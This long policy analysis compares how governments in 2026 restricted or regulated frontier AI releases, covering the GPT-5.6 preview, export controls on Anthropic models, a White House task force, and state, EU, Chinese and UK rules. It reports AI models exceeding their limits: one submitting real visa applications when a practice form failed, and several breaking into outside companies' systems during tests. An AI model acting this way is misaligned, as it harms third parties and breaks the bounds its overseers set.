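OpenAI was about to launch GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology asked OpenAI to limit the initial release to a small set of partners. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. Its source said officials made the request because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and they wanted to be sure of the safeguards. Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief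 executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June, and wanted confirmation that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

OpenAI complied two days later by releasing the model's three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, in a limited preview. It wrote that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, developers and cyber defenders.

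Accounts of the government's role in the preview differ. OpenAI wrote only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, relaying a report by The Information, described case-by-case approval of customers, and both Axios and Wingrove and Metz wrote that the government had approved the partners. Approval would give officials control over who gets access, which notice alone would not. The press accounts are probably closer to what happened, because OpenAI had reason to choose the milder wording and its statement does not deny that officials approved the partners.

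On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. The preview had lasted 12 days by then, well under the 30 days in the executive order. But OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone on 26 June, so all 12 days were a delay. Altman had told staff to expect a couple of weeks.

| Model | What the government did | How long users went without it | How it returned |
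|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Everyone, for about 19 days | Controls lifted on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier and agreed to conditions |
| Mythos 5 | Imposed the same controls | Everyone, for about two weeks | Approved US organisations from 26 June; controls lifted on 30 June |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited preview | The public, for at least 12 days after the planned launch | Government clearance, reported on 8 July |

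Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its own restrictions as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. They were legally voluntary, since nobody ordered OpenAI to wait, but OpenAI agreed to wait while Anthropic's two best models were offline by government order. Fear of a similar order cannot fully explain OpenAI's decision, because Axios' source said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic switched its models off.

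#### Officials and the choice of customers

By the start of July, federal officials were checking models and also influencing who could use them and when. Anthropic had chosen its Glasswing partners itself in April, but on 30 June it was still coordinating with the government on when its other partners, American and foreign, could regain access to Mythos 5. OpenAI's first GPT-5.6 customers had also needed government approval. The executive order provided for joint selection of partners, but agencies had not finished the framework meant to govern it, and TechSpot found it unclear what criteria customers had to meet.

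Officials were now helping to decide which security companies got early access. This is a different kind of power from a say over safety, because those companies compete on early access. Foreign organisations had even more at stake, because the June directive was based on nationality. Sobhan reported that some European lawmakers described Washington's ability to cut off access as a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for Europe to build its own AI.

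### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework was complete and that industry partners would meet the next day to discuss it. The official gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that smaller AI companies disliked not being told what the framework contained.

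The framework covers the top products of US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic but exempts open-weight models, according to three unnamed people who spoke to Politico (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). The exemption does not come from the executive order, which defines a covered model by what it can do, regardless of how the developer releases it.

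One argument for the exemption is that open-weight models in August were less capable than the best American ones, so few would have reached a threshold set for Mythos-like skill. Another is that many come from Chinese developers, on whom a voluntary American scheme would have little effect. The administration also wanted to avoid rules so burdensome that the United States would lose the technology race to China.

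The exemption depends on how a developer releases a model, not on how dangerous the model is. Once an open-weight model reaches the threshold, its developer could publish it without review, while a competitor with an equally capable hosted model would go through review. Nobody can withdraw the open-weight model after it is published. The exemption is therefore easy to defend only while open models remain below the threshold. It could also encourage developers to publish their weights to avoid review, though they would be giving away their product.

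The framework's text was still secret two months later. On 13 October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had been allowed to read it, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such a restriction would matter because foreign bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute, do some of the testing.

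### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn, the administration shifted its focus from how companies release models to how they control them during development. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reported that the commitment's four points centred on independent audits and strong internal controls, and concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

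Early in October, Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence ("super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's term for advanced AI). *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reported that its first action again concerned Anthropic. An Anthropic model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the model filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said that nobody had compromised its systems.

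Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government and disclosed it publicly in October. The Force responded by demanding that all developers immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly repair any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Force's leaders warned they would not tolerate late reports, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The complaint about delay had some basis, since the first applications dated from May, but the response can also be seen as a public scolding of a company that had reported itself.

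The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) first reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Members commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, but discussed no new laws or rules. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, took on designing a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

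Guidance on what to report followed a day later. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) describes ten voluntary practices, from designing technical controls to notifying the government and informing the public. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits their operator set to define the task or keep humans in charge. The visa applications would seem to fit this definition, but a break-in that a criminal told the model to carry out would not, because someone instructed it.

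Reports of this kind can reach the government long before a launch, because the guidance covers training and testing. They work as a sort of pre-release notice, triggered by the model's behaviour rather than the developer's release plans. The demand burdens companies that monitor their models closely the most, since a developer that keeps poor logs will find fewer incidents to report. A proposal to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents might ease this. The Force urged agencies to do so in November, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, but Emergent is a software vendor, so the report needs better confirmation. At the end of that month, companies were still deciding for themselves how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

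### The position in December

The Force has since put dates on the September commitments, which originally had none. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the list that the White House published on 3 December. By the end of the year, each of the six companies is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. (The list names SpaceX where Duball had xAI.)

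These pledges are also voluntary, cover only the developers that signed them, and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. The deadlines aren't tied to model releases, so a company could release a model in January before its auditor had examined anything. Companies that already have safety teams and outside testers will find the pledges easiest to keep.

The Commerce Department's testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A developer that suspects political motives behind a test result has less reason to accept it, which is a particular problem because the testing scheme relies on developers' consent.

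### Is this licensing?

Critics of different political leanings argue that the government now effectively licenses frontier models. Dean Ball argued this early, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview. When Trump signed the order, Ball had predicted that its voluntary programme would be a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and he thought the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved him right.

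Adam Conner made this argument at more length in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that no single step created a licensing system, but argued that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. He saw the export controls as an implicit threat to every later model, and the July clearance as the point when government approval became formal practice. He added that because the rules are secret, officials could favour one company over another, or give only one political party early access before an election, without anyone finding out.

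The White House says it does not license models, most clearly in section 3(c) of the order. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, took that clause to mean the end of plans for an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. It also observed that the order creates much of what a compulsory system would need, above all a government test for when a model has become dangerous.

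A voluntary scheme works like licensing in practice if developers cannot launch until the government answers. By that measure, GPT-5.6 was close to a licensed product. OpenAI wanted to launch on 26 June, but officials asked it to wait, and it launched the model broadly once they agreed. No statute barred OpenAI from going ahead, but the Commerce Department had just shown that it could take a model offline within hours.

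The Fable case supports Conner's argument less than he suggests. He wrote that the administration was punishing companies for not complying with its requests. But Anthropic had let officials test the model before launch, and it could not have refused to join the agencies' framework, which had not yet been written. The controls followed a report of a jailbreak. They were a recall of a product already on sale, which governments can order in many industries where sellers need no licence. Conner acknowledged that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

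Over the summer, the government showed it could hold a model back, doing so twice within two weeks under no published standard. It is harder to tell whether this has since become routine, because the framework remains secret. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) evidently think it has, since they wrote in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had described that approach as a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

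For competing developers, the lack of rules may matter more than whether the process is called voluntary. Under a licensing system, applicants at least know what to submit and when to expect an answer. Since June, an American company with a highly capable hosted model has had to plan for a delay of unknown length, while developers of open-weight models have reportedly been exempt. A company could test whether the process is voluntary by launching despite a request to wait, but it would be risking its best product.

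## What do laws and bills require before release, and which developers do they cover?

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to developers of the most capable models. Laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027, and the main bills in Congress are still proposals. Unlike the White House's framework, all of these texts are public, so developers can look up what they must do and when. Most of them require developers to produce documents but not to delay release.

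### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer", with more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

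Every frontier developer must publish a short report on a new model "before, or concurrently with" deploying it. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outsiders took part in them. It must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it decides that a capability is dangerous, how it responds to dangerous capabilities and how it protects the model's weights. No state official has to approve any of this.

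The law defines deployment as giving a model to a third party for use. This excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate the model, so a developer can send a model to outside testers without publishing anything. A gated release such as Project Glasswing probably counts as deployment, because the partners used the model to secure their own systems. If so, a developer that stages its release would have to publish at the first, narrow stage, and its rivals would learn about the model months before most customers could buy it. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, which limits the harm from early disclosure.

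California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, including for breaking its own framework. Smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but don't face these fines. The law sets no minimum standard for the promises in a framework, so a developer that makes strict, specific promises can break more of them than one that makes vague promises.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk is narrower than the range of dangerous capabilities that developers now gate. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon counts, as does a cyberattack that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight. The definition might therefore exclude a model that guides a criminal step by step through a computer break-in, although Anthropic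 gated Mythos partly to prevent that kind of help.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act was much stricter when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that this version prohibited large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also required a yearly independent audit and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amended version, signed on 27 March 2026, drops the prohibition and the audit and cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

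Most of New York's remaining requirements follow California's, including the rule that the report on a new model is due by the day of deployment. But California gives developers 15 days to report a safety incident, while the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives them 72 hours from when they can reasonably believe one has occurred. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone's life or physical safety is in imminent danger.

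New York also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid a fee. This resembles licensing, but the statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts and does not describe the model's dangers. The state's Department of Financial Services could ask for more later, since it has broad power to make rules, including on further reporting, according to Cooley.

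Illinois adopted an audit requirement in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, and many of the law's duties start in 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The engrossed bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 2027, and to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor from 2028. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer or be paid based on its findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it.

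The audit happens once a year, regardless of when models are released. Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and early December 2026, so a model could be released and superseded between two audits. The audit is more likely to catch a developer that habitually ignores its own framework than to stop a single hasty release.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The threshold in the European Union's AI Act (2024) is ten times lower. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities.

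The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing well ahead, so this notice can be due during training, long before release. No waiting period follows the notice. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, secure the model and report serious incidents.

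The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out procedures for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary. A signatory sends the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, a safety framework and a separate report on each model that poses systemic risk. In the report, the developer explains why it considers the remaining risks acceptable. The report is due by the time the model goes on sale in the EU, but a signatory with good reason for delay can send an interim version by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Developers that haven't signed must still meet the Act's duties and show in some other way that they do.

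These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million for a violation in California. The threat of a recall could make a developer cautious about its launch date even though no rule requires it to wait.

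The Act exempts free and open-source models from some of its paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The White House's reported exemption has no such limit.

### The FRONTIER Act and other federal bills

In mid-2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) found that it would require much the same frameworks, model reports and incident reports as the state laws. The draft would add a review every six months by a licensed independent organisation. For three years, it would also stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models. This ban is much narrower than the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a budget bill in July 2025.

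The two sponsors then developed the part on frontier models into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) announced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and the page still listed no further action in September.

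The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower ones. It measures revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration, reports on internal use |
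| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An auditor would check only whether the developer had followed its own framework. The government would also set minimum requirements for frameworks. Together, these provisions would make it harder for a developer to comply by promising very little. The verifier would have reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if it approved a model whose safeguards turned out to be inadequate.

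The bill also treats gated releases more carefully than California does. A developer that deploys a model confidentially for security reasons could delay publishing its report until the first non-confidential deployment, as long as the government received the report by the start of the confidential one. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also broader, since it includes help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available.

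#### Emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a particular model, but it would not make every release wait. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes two kinds of order, both for models that present an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it with a fresh finding. A verifier that concluded a model posed such a risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

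An order could cover all use of a model, including the developer's own, or only certain users, purposes or channels of access. It would have to include the reasons for the restriction and what the developer must do to have it lifted. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day.

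Anthropic had none of these protections in June 2026, when the Commerce Department's directive took Fable and Mythos offline. Emergency orders would become the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. An official might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason, such as ordinary export policy.

The bill would also override the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Developers would then follow one set of rules instead of three, but the states could no longer impose stricter rules on the same subjects.

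#### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more direct control on releases. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act* (S. 2938), would create a testing programme at the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Nobody could deploy such a model without joining the programme and giving the department whatever it asked for, which could include the code and the weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million a day. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee when it was introduced.

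S. 2938 would require a developer to cooperate with testing, but it doesn't make release depend on a good result, so it is not quite licensing as defined earlier. The bill also sets no deadline for the department to finish. If officials kept asking for more material, a developer could wait longer than under a fixed 30-day period.

### China and the United Kingdom

China requires clearance before some launches. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, this is a form of licensing, because the internet regulator examines a chatbot before adding it to the list of registered services.

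The examination focuses on what the chatbot says, especially about politics. A model that is very good at hacking could still pass easily. The measures also exempt developers that don't offer a service to the Chinese public, so they are a poor check on a Chinese company that publishes weights for users abroad.

In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and offers simplified licences for open-source exports. The draft would therefore do little to restrict a capable model whose weights anyone can already download. A company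 installing a closed model in a foreign customer's data centre could face a longer licensing process.

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with their developers, as it did with Fable 5's safeguards. Developers can legally decline and launch when they like. Only those that volunteer spend staff time on the tests or risk an awkward finding just before launch, but they also get free expert help.

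### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Due before or at release | Must release wait? | Main exemptions | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | 10²⁶ operations | Model report; large developers add risk summaries | No | Revenue of $500 million or less: most duties, and all fines | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | As in California, plus a filing on ownership | Only until a large developer has filed and paid | As in California for most duties; universities doing research | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
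| Illinois (from January 2027) | 10²⁶ operations | As in New York; framework and audit from 2028 | Only until a large developer has filed and paid | Revenue of $500 million or less: most duties, and the main fines | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act (in force) | 10²⁵ operations, or designation | Notice within two weeks of the threshold; signatories of the Code add a model report | No | Research before a model reaches the market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
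| Great American AI Act (draft) | 10²⁶ operations | Model report | No | Revenue of $50 million or less | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
| FRONTIER Act (in committee) | 10²⁶ operations | Model report; large developers also register | No, unless the Secretary issues an emergency order | Lower tiers: audits or verification | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for breaking an order |
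| S. 2938 (bill) | 10²⁶ operations | Whatever the testing programme asks for | Possibly, with no time limit | Models below the threshold | At least $1 million per day |
| China, public services (in force) | A public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Yes | Services not offered to the Chinese public | Warnings, suspension, or fines under other laws |
| United Kingdom (voluntary) | Agreement with the developer | Access for testers | No | Anyone who declines | None |

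Laws in force in the United States and Europe require developers to file paperwork and disclose some otherwise secret information, but they barely delay releases. The delays of 2026 came from an export-control directive and an informal request, neither of which relied on these laws. Most of these laws use computing power to determine what they cover, whereas Executive Order 14409 uses cyber capability.

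### Which developers each rule misses

| Rule | Small revenue | Low training compute | Open weights | Foreign | Internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three state laws | Basic duties | Missed | Covered | Covered, but hard to enforce | Large developers report |
| EU AI Act | Covered | Missed, unless the Commission designates the model | Covered | Covered if on the EU market | Mostly missed |
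| Great American AI Act | Missed | Missed | Covered | Covered, but hard to enforce | Large developers report |
| FRONTIER Act | Basic duties | Missed | Covered | Covered, but hard to enforce | Large developers report; emergency orders can reach anyone |
| S. 2938 | Covered | Missed | Covered | Covered, but hard to enforce | Missed |
| China, public services | Covered | Covered | Missed unless someone offers a service | Covered if serving the Chinese public | Missed |
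| United Kingdom | May decline | May decline | May decline | May decline | May decline |

Revenue is a rough measure of danger because a new company can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a leading model before it sells anything. A company that spent $3 billion on AI and earned $40 million over three years would stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, because the large tier requires both high spending and revenue above $50 million. New York's original law avoided this problem by measuring what a developer spent on computing. California's legislators recognized part of it, finding in AGORA's text that smaller companies' models may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. The FRONTIER Act's tiers do spare small companies the cost of audits, which is how Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, defended them in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's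 announcement.

The most consistent gap in the American rules is that they don't cover models trained with relatively little compute. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters at a time and trains on 100 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European threshold but under the American one. Distillation can also keep a model under a threshold. New York's original law covered models made by distilling a frontier model, but the amendments removed that clause.

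As training methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach a given capability, so a fixed threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to consider efficiency gains when they review the threshold, but the U.S. House of Representatives' text only lets them raise it, which would make this problem hard to correct. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year from 2027, though the legislature would have to adopt them.

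Most of these laws formally cover open-weight models, but the duties fall on whoever trained the original. Someone who downloads a model and strips out its safety training with little compute would not be a frontier developer in California, because they have not used 10²⁶ operations. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would extend to altered versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people knowingly acting with them, so anyone else who already had a copy could keep using it.

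These laws are difficult to enforce against foreign developers. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating even partly in the state, so a Chinese model that New Yorkers use could qualify. California's law sets no territorial limit, but Cooley notes that the state's courts generally presume that its laws don't apply outside the state. A foreign company with American customers and offices risks its American business if it ignores these laws, but one that only publishes weights from abroad may have no American assets for a court to seize. The EU requires foreign developers to appoint a representative in Europe, which gives the Commission someone to contact but doesn't guarantee that a developer will pay a fine.

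A model can cause harm during internal use, before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The summaries are confidential, and smaller developers don't have to submit them. The EU's AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. S. 2938 would apply only once a model left its developer's custody, so a company could use a dangerous model internally for years without entering the bill's testing programme.

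## Why might these requirements burden careful developers most?

A release rule that nominally applies to every developer can still burden careful ones more. This could happen in five ways, any of which can occur without the others. The rule may take effect only when a developer finds something dangerous. It may bind only developers that volunteer, or it may exempt some rivals and not reach foreign ones. It may expose companies that report problems to punishment. It may also add a government waiting period to a delay the developer has already chosen.

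### Rules triggered by a developer's own findings

Some duties begin only when a developer learns of a possible danger. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they can reasonably believe one has occurred. Under Executive Order 14409, the government runs the decisive test only after a developer asks for it. A developer that never checks its models for hacking skill will not find a reason to slow down, file a report or request the government's test.

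Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and a developer that finds it must comply with the rule at a cost of $K$. A careful developer's tests find the capability with probability $t_c$, and a less responsible developer's tests find it with a lower probability, $t_l$. On average, the rule costs the careful developer $(t_c - t_l)K$ more, only because it tested more thoroughly.

Direct evidence that developers avoid testing for this reason is scarce, since a company that skips a test rarely announces it. The best illustration is an allegation about OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, recounted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). The model had reached OpenAI's own "high" rating for cybersecurity, and OpenAI allegedly released it without some of the safeguards that critics thought the rating required. If so, OpenAI fell short of its own rules, but critics could make the accusation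 only because OpenAI had a rating scale and applied it.

Testing by outsiders is the natural remedy. If an outside tester examines every model and finds the capability with probability $s$, independently of the developer's own tests, the careful developer's disadvantage shrinks to

$$(1-s)(t_c - t_l)K.$$

An outside test that catches four cases in five therefore removes four-fifths of the disadvantage. ARI would also have developers write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Energy and aviation companies have long had to show safety this way before operating. A safety case puts a developer that has not tested its model at a disadvantage, because it has no evidence to include.

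Outside testing is still incomplete. According to Stan, the external auditors due by the end of December will work at Meta and Google as well as Anthropic and OpenAI, so they will reach companies with different habits. But the companies will hire the auditors themselves, and developers outside the group of six have promised nothing. Outsiders can also test a model once it is on sale, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable. This catches developers that never checked for dangerous capabilities, but it comes too late for a model whose weights are already public.

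This mechanism has little effect on which developers the state laws and the EU's AI Act cover, because those laws rely mainly on training compute, which a developer cannot avoid knowing. It has more effect on what a covered developer has to report.

### Voluntary and weakly enforced rules

A voluntary scheme burdens only the developers who join it. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that OpenAI, Google and others had submitted their latest models for White House review by late June, while officials were still urging Meta to do the same. While Meta stayed out, it could launch a model without assigning staff to the review or answering awkward questions about the model's design. Meta had also refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice. ARI praised Anthropic for withholding Mythos Preview but argued that little would reliably compel the next developer with a similar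 model to withhold it.

Rules that sound compulsory can have the same weakness. When the Super Intelligence Force demanded incident reports in October, it said the process was "not optional", but its statement did not make clear how officials would enforce the demand or what the penalties would be (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). A company that reports promptly gives officials a record of its failures, while one that stays silent risks an unspecified penalty.

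Voluntary promises may rarely add much burden, because companies tend to accept terms they already meet, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with the executive order. If so, a careful developer's disadvantage comes mostly from restraint it would have shown anyway.

The word "voluntary" understates the pressure to take part. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 though no legal order required it to. Meta, the holdout in June, was among the six companies that signed the White House commitments in September. Signing a pledge is easier than submitting a model, but Meta's change of position suggests that large American companies find it hard to stay out for long, because they have government contracts, export permissions and antitrust cases to think about. That pressure is much weaker on small start-ups, and weaker still on foreign developers with no business in the United States.

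### Rivals outside the rules

If a rule doesn't cover a rival, the rival can sell what the careful developer is holding back. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), a forecast by the geopolitical analysis firm Stratfor, warned on 30 June that the new limits on releases and exports threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The reported exemption for open-weight models could similarly help rivals inside the United States.

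Customers may leave even if no rival has an equally good model. Dean Ball told Axios that the government's willingness to cut off foreign access to the best American models so abruptly showed that its decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind their own AI export programme. At a G7 summit that week, governments were discussing how to depend less on American companies. A European bank that lost Fable for 19 days might reasonably prefer a weaker model that no American official can switch off. The careful developer would then lose the customer because its supply looks unreliable.

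The usual reply is that exempt and foreign rivals are behind. If the best open-weight models are months behind, a delay of a few weeks does not let their developers offer the same capability first. The delays of June 2026 lasted between 12 and 19 days. A fixed delay also does not accumulate from one model to the next. A developer that releases every model three weeks late loses three weeks of its lead in total, as long as its research continues at the same speed. A rule that also interrupts research, as OpenAI's own framework did with Astra, can shorten the lead further.

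This reply is convincing when the nearest rival is far behind, but less so when it is only a few weeks behind. That rival may face the same rule but finish its review sooner, or it may launch while officials are still deciding what to do about the leading developer.

Gated access can also keep rivals behind for longer. ARI points to reports that Chinese developers have run massive campaigns to train their models on the answers of American ones. Without access to a model, rivals can't collect its answers, so a developer that limits access protects some of its lead. This protection ends at general release, and it doesn't stop rivals from reaching the same capability through their own research.

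### Sanctions after disclosure

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems during a test. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that Claude had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) covers four incidents. The instructions in those tests described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the real internet. Two competitors, Meta and Google, then confirmed incidents of their own, which were reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026).

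The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, had opened a probe during the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI each a civil subpoena of more than 50 pages. The agency wanted documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Twelve days later it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, on the day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. People at other AI companies had received such demands too, but the agency would not say which companies, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

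In Europe, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the EU's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). By early December, the European Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

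| Company | Outside systems its models entered | US demands made public in October | EU inquiry reported by December |
|---|---|---|---|
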